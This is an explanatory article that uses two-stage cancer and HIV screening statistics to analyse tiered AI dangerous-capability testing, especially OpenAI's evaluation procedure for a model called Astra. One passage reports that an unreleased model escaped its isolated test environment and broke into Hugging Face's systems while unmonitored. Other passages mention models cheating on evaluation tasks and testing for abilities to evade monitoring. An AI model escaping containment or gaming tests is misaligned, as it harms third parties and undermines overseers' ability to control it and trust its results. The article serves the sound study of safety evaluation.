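# Two-stage screening in medicine and statistics as a model for tiered AI capability testing

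## Two-stage screening and tiered AI capability testing

Two-stage screening is a way to find a rare condition in a large group of people. Everyone takes a cheap first test, and only those who test positive take a second, more accurate and more expensive test. Screening for bowel cancer often works this way. People collect a stool sample at home and post it to a laboratory, which measures traces of blood too faint to see. Those whose sample contains more than a set amount are invited to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera along the large bowel.

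Some health services skip the stool test and offer everyone a colonoscopy, but that is a lot to ask of people who mostly have nothing wrong with them. The patient has to empty the bowel beforehand and often takes a sedative, a trained specialist has to perform the examination, and the instrument occasionally causes bleeding or tears the bowel wall.

AI companies use a similar arrangement. Before they release a new model, they want to know whether it could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. Experts can investigate this at length, but suitable experts are scarce and new models come out every few months. So the companies run automated tests first and use the scores to help decide whether experts should investigate further. Medical statisticians worked out long ago how to calculate what such an arrangement catches and misses, starting from a table with four cells.

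### The two-by-two table

Suppose that 10,000 people take the cheap first test, the screen, and that 100 of them have the disease. The share of true cases in the group, here 1%, is the base rate (doctors usually call it prevalence). The screen's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it marks positive, here 0.80, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it marks negative, here 0.95. These are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular stool test.

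| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 80 (true positives) | 495 (false alarms) | 575 |
| Screen negative | 20 (misses) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns: 80 of the 100 people with the disease test positive, and 9,405 of the 9,900 without it test negative. Someone who has just opened a letter with a positive result needs the row instead. Of the 575 people who got that letter, 80 have the disease, which is about 14%. This is the positive predictive value, the probability that a positive result is correct. In general,

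positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)],

and here 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.0495) = 0.139.

Only 14% of people who test positive have the disease, because false positives far outnumber true positives. Of 9,900 healthy people, 5% (495) test positive, compared with 80% (80) of 100 sick people. People often expect a much higher figure because a specificity of 0.95 sounds like a 95% chance of being right. A positive result is still informative, since the probability of disease was only 1% before the test.

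The negative predictive value, the probability that a negative result is correct, is 9,405 ÷ 9,425, or 99.8%. This makes the screen look better than it is, because a doctor who told all 10,000 people they were healthy, without testing anyone, would be right 99% of the time.

Screening first means the programme carries out 575 colonoscopies instead of 10,000, on people who are about 14 times as likely as average to have the disease. However, the screen misses 20 people who have the disease. A colonoscopy can clear someone who had a false alarm, but it can't correct these misses because people who screen negative aren't given one.

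### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

The AI counterpart of a diagnosis is a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

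Other developers have published similar policies, though the details differ between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, lists a timetable for evaluations and an intention not to underestimate a model's capabilities among the shared elements.

Nobody can test the High threshold in biology directly, since that would mean letting novices try to make a weapon with the model's help. Testers use substitutes instead, some much closer to that test than others.

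Automated evaluations are the cheapest. They are sets of questions or tasks that a computer can give to a model and grade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its model Astra, describes one that OpenAI used that year, with 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and 36 experts attempted them to provide a human baseline, scoring 22.1% on average. Preparing such a test takes a good deal of expert labour, but it only has to be done once, and each new model can then take the test at little cost.

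In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help or behaviour out of a model. A biologist may spend days in conversation with it, noting where its advice would fail in practice and trying another approach when it refuses. A security researcher may test whether it can break into a real browser. Unlike a fixed list of questions, red-teaming lets testers follow up on unexpected results, but it requires people with rare skills and has to be repeated for each new model.

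An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The usual design comes from medicine. The organisers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and give both groups the same task. In the most realistic trials, the volunteers work at a laboratory bench on harmless procedures that require similar skills. These trials come closest to answering the High threshold's question about what novices can achieve. They are also the slowest method, because the organisers have to recruit enough people to tell a real difference from chance, find laboratory space and supervision, and wait while the experiments run.

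Even a short outside assessment can run out of time before a release. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. OpenAI reported that the institute could not complete the part of its work in which the model acted on multi-step tasks, and that it warned that the short testing time had limited the depth of its analysis.

### OpenAI's two-tier procedure

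Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, contains the clearest written example of a two-stage procedure in AI testing. OpenAI said that improvements in reasoning had let it release better models more often, so it wanted evaluations that could keep pace and periodic deeper investigations to check that those evaluations were sound.

Before the first test, OpenAI decides which models need testing. The procedure applies when it releases or changes a model that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier safeguards report already deals with the risks at that level. This covers every frontier model meant for outside release, major advances in agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) even if only staff will use them, and significant changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. A model that OpenAI derives from one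 below the High threshold will normally need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a jump in ability.

Every covered model next goes through what OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations", automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The capability threshold itself is something a model could do in the world, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. For the virology questions, the indicative threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored.

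The testers try to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. They use its highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report, with any remarks that affect how to read them, and the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. Under the framework the group has three options:

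- It can determine that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and recommend the corresponding safeguards.
- It can determine that the model has not crossed one. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action.
- It can recommend a "deep dive" if it needs more evidence.

A deep dive may include red-teaming by human experts, consultations, expensive outside work such as laboratory studies, and anything else the group asks for. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

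A set of low scores may therefore end the inquiry. The procedure does not require anyone to look further at a model that scored low, though the group may do so, because the framework allows for judgement based on all the available evidence, including doubts about the tests themselves.

High scores do not automatically lead to a deep dive either. Even when the automated results suggest that a model is at or near a Critical threshold, OpenAI's advisory group has discretion over when to request one. Bowel screening programmes are stricter. They routinely offer a colonoscopy after a positive stool test, and no surgeon would operate on the stool test alone. The advisory group can do something similar to operating at that stage, by recommending safeguards based on the automated scores. This is reasonable if unnecessary safeguards do much less damage than an undetected capability, but a false alarm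 at the first stage may never be discovered.

### The procedure applied to one model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its decisions about the model show how loosely the two tiers can be linked in practice. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI ran four automated evaluations. Because the model refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as successes, as a cautious upper estimate.

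| Evaluation | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

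OpenAI counted three of the four evaluations as above their indicative thresholds and treated Astra as High. On the raw scores, only two were above, because the tacit-knowledge result depends entirely on how refusals are counted. OpenAI added that two of the evaluations may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them. It also had evidence from red-teaming, outside testing and earlier uplift trials, but it based its stated conclusion on the automated scores and called that conclusion precautionary. It said that further laboratory uplift trials might change the finding. In medical terms, OpenAI began treatment after a positive screen, without waiting for a confirmatory test.

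Four other evaluations for the Critical threshold in biology required the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a protein would affect its function. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. An outside organisation, SecureBio, also tested Astra's biological abilities, partly through manual evaluation by experts, but the reason OpenAI gave for its conclusion was the four low scores.

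Cybersecurity testing was more like a medical pathway. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability after early evaluations and expert assessments. It tightened security around the model and continued testing. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, but some of those flaws were suspected to have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

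Experts then set the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Opening a file was enough for the browser attack to run commands on the host computer. OpenAI made its first Critical designation based on all this evidence. The expert work seems to have mattered a great deal, because the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is about finding and exploiting new flaws in well-protected systems, and a perfect score on old flaws could not show that the model was able to do this.

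### What is in force now

The Astra decisions came during a wider revision of OpenAI's safety rules. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to the company's chief scientist, it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

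On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, promises to "evolve" the framework and lists changes already under way in monitoring, the isolation of research computers, and training models to behave as intended. None of these changes concerns the scalable evaluations, the indicative thresholds or the deep dives, and the Astra report two weeks later still relied on indicative thresholds.

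Two later documents added requirements around the tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, has early guidelines for documenting that a training run is safe before it continues. The company said it was working towards full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and was still developing a framework to codify the practice.

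On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers the whole path from training to release. A detailed account in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by staff, and outside release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Before staff can use a model outside the isolated research environment, it is also tested on whether it behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor. These tests assess the model's conduct, which is considered alongside its capabilities.

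The November document comes closest to the second tier in its provision that outside parties test the most capable models before release. Version 2 already allowed for independent testing where OpenAI thought a deployment warranted it and testers were available. In the November document, such testing sounds more like a regular step, but no particular action is tied to a low or high automated score.

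The two-tier procedure of April 2025 is still in force in December 2026, with a rewrite promised and a newer system of reviews around it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document for regulators in California and the European Union, restates the procedure's main elements: automated evaluations with levels set in advance, then red-teaming and outside evaluations as additional evidence. It also includes an explicit rule of caution, under which OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

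### How the two practices correspond

In the comparison with bowel screening, the person corresponds to a model, or strictly to a deployment of a model, since the same model can be retested after a significant change, much as people repeat the stool test every year or two. A developer tests a handful of models, while a health service tests thousands of people. For a single model, the base rate therefore has to mean a prior probability, which is a judgement made before testing about how likely the model is to have the capability.

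The dangerous capability corresponds to the disease. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because a tumour is there whether or not anyone looks for it, while testers see a capability only if they manage to elicit it.

The indicative threshold corresponds to the cutoff, the amount of blood in the sample at which a person is invited to have the second test, a colonoscopy. OpenAI has several indicative thresholds for each capability and no fixed rule for combining them. Red-teaming, along with uplift trials when there is time for them, corresponds to the colonoscopy.

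The four cells of the table also apply to AI capability testing. A true positive is a model that has the capability and scores above the cutoff, and a true negative is one that lacks it and scores below. A false alarm is a model that scores above the cutoff but cannot do the dangerous thing in practice, so its users face unnecessary restrictions. A miss is a model that has the capability but scores below the cutoff, so the developer releases it without the promised safeguards.

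## How errors combine when one test decides who gets the next

Of the 10,000 people screened, 575 tested positive, 80 of them with the disease and 495 without. Suppose all 575 then have a full assessment with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. It finds the disease in 76 of the 80 people who have it. It also gives a positive result to 2% of the 495 healthy people, or about 10. Of the 86 people with two positive results, 88% have the disease, compared with 14% of the 575 who tested positive on the screen.

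### Two ways to combine two tests

In this arrangement, a person with the disease gets a diagnosis only by testing positive twice. If the tests err independently of each other, the probability of that is the product of the two sensitivities. The probability that a healthy person gets two false positives is also a product:

combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

combined false-positive rate = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

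Se and Sp stand for sensitivity and specificity, with 1 for the screen and 2 for the full assessment. Statisticians call it testing in series when one test decides who gets the next. Adding the full assessment lowers sensitivity only from 0.80 to 0.76 and divides the false-positive rate by 50.

A programme can also treat a positive result on either test as enough, which statisticians call testing in parallel. A case then escapes only if both tests miss it, so the misses multiply, and a healthy person has to test negative twice to be cleared:

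combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂) = 1 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.99

combined specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂ = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931

| | Cases found (of 100) | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Full assessments carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0 |
| Full assessment for everyone | 95 | 198 | 32% | 10,000 |
| Both must be positive | 76 | 10 | 88% | 575 |
| Either is enough | 99 | 683 | 13% | 9,425 |

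Despite the name, parallel tests can be given one after the other. Anyone who tests positive on the screen already counts as positive, so only people who test negative need the full assessment. When the disease is rare, that is nearly everyone, so the screen saves very few full assessments.

Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, worked through both rules for COVID-19, combining a rapid antigen test (sensitivity 70%, specificity 97%) with a laboratory PCR test (90% and 98%). Using PCR to confirm the rapid test's positives gives a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 99.94%. Using it to recheck the negatives gives 97% and 95.06%. Reversing the order of the tests doesn't change these figures, because the same rates are multiplied together, but it does change the cost. If 20% of 100,000 people are infected and the second test is used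 to confirm positives, starting with the rapid test requires 16,400 PCR tests, while starting with PCR requires 100,000. In either order, this rule produces only 48 false alarms but misses 7,400 of the 20,000 infected people.

### The first test sets a ceiling

The screen missed 20 people with the disease, and they never reach the full assessment, so the combined sensitivity of a series cannot exceed that of its first test. A perfect full assessment would find four more cases than the one in the example, whereas raising the screen's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 would find nine or ten more.

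The World Health Organization's rules for HIV testing take account of this. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* explains that one negative result on the first test is enough for a final negative, while a positive diagnosis takes two or three positive results in a row. The guidelines require every test in the sequence to have a sensitivity of at least 99%.

Few screening programmes can start with a test that good. In *The validation of a three-stage screening methodology for detecting active convulsive epilepsy*, Ngugi, Bottomley and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of starting with a weaker one. They ran their survey in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, where fieldworkers already visited every household for a regular census. During the visit, a fieldworker asked a senior member of the household two questions about convulsions in the family. If the answers suggested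 a history of convulsions, a better-trained interviewer visited within a week and gave the person concerned or their carer a detailed questionnaire. People who still looked like possible cases then saw an experienced clinician.

To find out what this procedure missed, clinicians later interviewed a random sample of the population, including people whose households had reported no convulsions. They found 35 cases among 4,442 people.

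| Stages applied | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household questions | 20 | 15 | 101 | 57.1% | 97.7% |
| Household questions and questionnaire | 18 | 17 | 6 | 51.4% | 99.9% |
| All three | 17 | 18 | 0 | 48.6% | 100% |

Together, the later stages removed all 101 false alarms and lost only three of the 20 cases that reached them. The survey still missed more than half the cases, because 15 of its 18 misses happened at the first stage. The specificity of 100% was guaranteed because the clinician's interview was both the last stage and the standard for judging the survey. With only 35 cases, the percentages are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the final sensitivity runs from 31% to 66%.

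Ngugi and colleagues estimated that the three-stage survey cost 37% less than a two-stage version in which clinicians would see everyone whose household reported convulsions. The two-stage version could still have found at most 20 of the 35 people with epilepsy, because clinicians would not have seen the other 15.

A two-step blood test for cancer also trades sensitivity for specificity. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 617 patients with newly diagnosed cancer and 580 people without it. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the tests. The first test measures seven proteins and costs $80. Anyone who scores above the cutoff takes a second test, which adds an analysis of DNA fragments in the blood and costs another $670.

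On its own, the protein test had a sensitivity of 49.9% and a specificity of 91.0%. Adding the second step lowered sensitivity to 39.9% and raised specificity to 99.3%. In a simulated programme for five million people, with sensitivities scaled down because cancers are harder to find in people without a diagnosis, the two steps found 21,280 cancers for $714 million. Giving everyone the more expensive test found 32,015 cancers for $3.75 billion. Whether the saving is worth missing about 10,700 more cancers depends on what else a health service could do with $3 billion.

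### When the tests share errors

The multiplication rule does not correctly predict the cancer study's results. The more expensive test alone had a sensitivity of 60.0% and a specificity of 98.3%. If the two tests erred independently, the pair would have a sensitivity of 0.499 × 0.600, or 29.9%, and a false-positive rate of 0.090 × 0.017, or 0.15%. The observed figures were 39.9% and 0.7%, so the pair found a third more cancers than the rule predicts and raised more than four times as many false alarms.

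The second test reuses the first test's protein measurements, so unusual protein levels in a healthy person can contribute to false positives on both. The second test gives a false positive for 1.7% of healthy people overall, but for about 8% of those the first test had already wrongly flagged.

Statisticians call this conditional dependence, which means the two results are related even among people who all have the disease, or who all lack it. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that the medical literature commonly assumes independence because it simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers do not usually report how their tests depend on one another.

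Correcting the rules takes one extra term for each group of people. Let c₊ be the covariance among people with the disease: how often both tests are positive, minus how often they would be if they were independent. Let c₋ be the same quantity among people without the disease. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal infection in sheep, give the corrected formulas:

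| | Both must be positive | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Se₁Se₂ + c₊ | 1 − [(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + c₊] |
| Specificity | 1 − [(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c₋] | Sp₁Sp₂ + c₋ |

In the cancer study, c₊ works out at about 0.10 and c₋ at about 0.0055.

Positive covariance between the tests can help or hurt, depending on the rule for combining them and on whether the people tested have the condition. When both tests must be positive, it helps if the tests tend to catch the same cases, since a case that tests positive on the screen will probably test positive on the full assessment too. It hurts if they tend to raise the same false alarms. When either positive is enough, the effects are reversed. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, singled out shared false alarms in series testing and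 shared misses in parallel testing as the two harmful combinations.

A series can therefore do better than independence would suggest. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI program that discarded the least suspicious mammograms and left the rest for a radiologist to read. The program's scores and the radiologist's had a correlation of 0.40 on images with cancer and only 0.09 on images without it, which is the favourable pattern. At one setting, the program had a sensitivity of 72.3% and the radiologist 76.3%. Independence would give the pair a sensitivity of 55.2%, the product of the two, but the pair reached 62.2%. The pair's specificity, 93.4%, was almost exactly what independence predicts. These results were calculated from past readings, so they assume that radiologists would read the same way if they knew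 the program had already removed the easy cases.

#### Shared false alarms

Correlated errors can harm a series most by adding false alarms. In the 10,000-person example, the false-positive rate after both tests was 0.001, so even a small c₋ can far exceed it. The covariance has an upper limit, 0.019 in this example, because two tests cannot share more false alarms than the more specific one raises.

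| Covariance among healthy people | False alarms after both tests | Combined specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 0.0095 (half the maximum) | 104 | 98.95% | 42% |
| 0.019 (maximum) | 198 | 98.0% | 28% |

In the bottom row, the screen wrongly flags everyone whom the full assessment would wrongly flag. Using both tests is therefore no more specific than using the full assessment alone, and the screen's only benefit is 9,425 fewer full assessments.

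If three HIV tests with false-positive rates of 2%, 1% and 1% erred independently, only two in every million uninfected people would test positive on all three. However, *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* explains that some people carry antibodies from another infection or an autoimmune disorder that also react with HIV tests. These antibodies can cause a false positive on one test after another.

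Health authorities now check for overlapping false positives before choosing their tests. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) brought together studies from 14 countries. Laboratories in each country ran several rapid tests on the same HIV-negative blood samples and looked for samples on which more than one test gave a false positive. Nine countries found at least one overlap. Three pairs of tests overlapped in Mali but not in Zambia, so one country cannot safely copy another's choice. Of the 12 countries that already had a sequence of rapid tests, 11 changed at least one test after the studies.

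#### Shared misses

Parallel testing has the opposite weakness. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied patients in Oxford who had symptoms of possible bowel cancer and took the stool test twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, counting a positive on either test would raise sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Sensitivity stayed at 90% because the patient whose cancer was missed the first time tested negative again. The second test added 48 false alarms and found no more cancers. Ten cases are too few to show that repeating the test is useless, but a tumour that does not bleed into the stool may well be missed every time.

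The first stage of the Kenyan survey missed people for a similar reason. Researchers gave a questionnaire about stigma to 13 of the 15 people whose households had denied any convulsions, and all 13 scored high, compared with 33% of the other people with epilepsy. A family that hides the illness from one census worker will probably hide it from the next, so asking the same two questions again would have found few of the people missed.

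### Batteries of AI evaluations

AI developers usually run several automated evaluations for each dangerous capability, and a cautious developer might call in experts if any one of them gives a high score. This is the parallel rule, and its main weakness is that the evaluations can all miss the same dangerous model.

Suppose each of four evaluations catches 80% of the models that have the capability. If their errors are independent, all four miss only one such model in 625. But the developer may run all four with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Suppose one capable model in ten needs a larger computing budget than the developer allows, and so scores low on every evaluation. Each evaluation catches eight-ninths of the other capable models, so its sensitivity is still 80%. All four now miss slightly more than one capable model in ten, and adding more evaluations with the same budget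 would make almost no difference.

The covariance formula gives the same result for any two of the evaluations. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) finds that when a hidden factor affects two tests, their covariance depends on the product of its effects on their sensitivities. Here the hidden factor is whether the budget is large enough, which it is for 90% of capable models. A large enough budget raises the sensitivity of each evaluation from zero to 0.889, so the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.889 × 0.889, or 0.071. Two evaluations together therefore miss 11% of capable models, instead of the 4% they would miss if their errors were independent. If the budget mattered for only one of them, the covariance would be zero.

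These numbers are invented, but budgets do cause failures of this kind. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a fixed allowance of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) runs out on the longest tasks first. One of its simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI has also run a suite of shorter cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks within that limit. But when the limit is too low, it affects many tasks together, so several failures provide little more evidence than one.

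Refusals can have the same effect. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, Astra's scores rose by 4 to 27 percentage points on all four biology evaluations for the High threshold. A model that declines to answer dangerous questions can look less capable on every test in a battery, even when the tests cover different subjects.

High scores can have a common cause too. AISI warns that cheating on tasks can make a model appear more capable than it is, and its staff read transcripts to check for cheating. A model may also have seen the answers to several published tests during training.

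#### Evaluations graded by AI

Evaluations with open-ended answers often rely on another language model to grade them, and developers may use several such judges to guard against mistakes. Judges share errors as well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges label about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

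effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r],

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation. For this panel it gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2.

Choosing more varied judges may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Choosing more accurate judges may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

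A judge can also serve as the second step in a series. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) considers automated red-teaming in which 5% of attacks on a model succeed. A crude scorer that looks for telltale phrases catches 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures, so only 14% of its positives are genuine. If a second scorer with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% checks those positives, 57% of the ones it confirms are genuine. That improvement depends on the scorers making different mistakes and disappears if the second repeats the first's, so the paper concludes that "two prompts to the same underlying model are not a cascade".

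#### Making the second test different

A second test is most useful when it changes the conditions that might have made the first one wrong. For example, OpenAI's second browser test of Astra used recently disclosed flaws, which the model was less likely to have memorised.

The same reasoning applies to experts. If red-teamers see only the models that scored high, they need to recognise the evaluations' false alarms, for instance by asking the model for help with a practical problem that no published test contains. If a developer also sends them a low-scoring model to check the evaluations, they need a larger budget, better tools or a version of the model that refuses less, because with the original setup they may miss a capability for the same reason the automated tests did.

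## Choosing the cutoff of the first test

The calculations so far took the screen's sensitivity and specificity as given, but a programme partly chooses them when it sets the cutoff. A stool test measures the amount of blood and an automated evaluation gives a percentage of correct answers, so the programme has to decide how high a result must be before a person or a model goes on to the full assessment.

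### The ROC curve

People with bowel cancer tend to have more blood in their stool than other people, but the two groups overlap, so no cutoff separates them completely. Lowering the cutoff catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between a test's sensitivity and its false-positive rate (1 − specificity). Sensitivity is on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate is on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible cutoff. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so strict that nobody tests positive and both rates are zero, to the top right, where it is so lax that everybody tests positive. The curve of a good test rises steeply at first and then flattens out.

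Metz (1979) explains in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* that the ROC curve does not depend on how common the disease is. It can depend on the mix of cases, because early disease may be harder to detect than advanced disease. Changing the cutoff only moves a programme along the curve, so reaching a higher curve requires a better test.

Njor, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *The optimal cut‐off value in fit‐based colorectal cancer screening*, traced such a curve for 531,828 people in Denmark, 2,547 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years of their stool test. The Danish cutoff was 100 nanograms of haemoglobin per millilitre of fluid in the sample bottle (ng/ml). That equals 20 micrograms per gram of stool (µg/g), the unit that England and the Netherlands use. At this cutoff the test had a sensitivity of 81.9% and a specificity of 93.7%. The figures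 for other cutoffs are estimates, because only people above 100 ng/ml had been offered a colonoscopy.

Each reduction in the cutoff adds less sensitivity, relative to the false positives it adds, than the one before. Lowering the cutoff from 1,000 to 900 ng/ml raises sensitivity by 1.3 percentage points and the false-positive rate by only 0.1 points. Lowering it from 100 to 80 raises sensitivity by 1.5 points and the false-positive rate by 0.9, a slope (the ratio of the two increases) of 1.7. From 45 to 40, the slope is only 0.3, because sensitivity rises by 2.2 points and the false-positive rate by 7.1.

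### The Youden rule

A common way to choose a cutoff, called the Youden rule, is to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The sum peaks where the slope of the curve falls to 1. In the Danish data that happens at 45 ng/ml, where the sum is 1.771, compared with 1.756 at 100 ng/ml. Lowering the cutoff from 100 to 45 ng/ml would find 14% to 17% more cancers but require 59% more colonoscopies, raising the number of colonoscopies needed to find one cancer from 17 to 24.

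The Youden rule gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, which statisticians describe as weighting the two errors equally. In Denmark, one point of specificity is about 5,000 people without cancer, while one point of sensitivity is about 25 people with it. The rule therefore treats one missed cancer as being as bad as roughly 200 unnecessary colonoscopies. That figure is the number of people without cancer for each person who has it, and nobody chose it for medical reasons. If the disease became half as common, the figure would double to about 400.

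Njor and colleagues doubted that equal weighting suited bowel screening and repeated the calculation with less weight on sensitivity. The last column of this table shows their weights as numbers of people, based on the ratio of 208 participants without cancer to each participant with it.

| Weight on sensitivity | Best cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Colonoscopies per cancer found | False alarms considered as bad as one miss |
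|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 ng/ml (9 µg/g) | 87.3% | 89.8% | 24 | 208 |
| 40% | 80 ng/ml (16 µg/g) | 83.4% | 92.8% | 19 | 139 |
| 35% | 125 ng/ml (25 µg/g) | 80.7% | 94.4% | 16 | 112 |
| 25% | 175 ng/ml (35 µg/g) | 78.4% | 95.4% | 14 | 69 |
| 15% | 350 ng/ml (70 µg/g) | 71.0% | 97.3% | 10 | 37 |

A curve drawn from few cases can mislead. Earlier studies of the stool test included between 8 and 89 cancers. One study put the best cutoff at 150 ng/ml because none of its few cancers happened to have a test result between 50 and 150.

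### The expected-cost rule

The alternative is to state the cost of each error openly. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss, compared with catching the same case, and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, compared with correctly leaving the same person alone. With p for the base rate, the average cost of the screen's errors per person tested is

p × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C_FP.

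Lowering the cutoff a little shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. It is worth doing as long as the saving on misses exceeds the extra cost of false alarms, and the two balance where

slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN).

The approach goes back to Metz's *Basic principles of ROC analysis* (1978), which used the average cost of diagnostic decisions to find the best compromise between the two errors. The Youden rule is the special case in which the right-hand side equals 1.

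Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, started from the single patient and asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should act. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the answer as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. With C_FN for B and C_FP for H, a doctor should act when

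probability of disease > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

For a screen, acting means referring the person for the full assessment. The two formulas are equivalent because the slope of the curve at any cutoff is the frequency of that exact score among true cases divided by its frequency among non-cases. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds for a person who scores exactly at the cutoff. The best cutoff is the score at which those odds equal C_FP ÷ C_FN.

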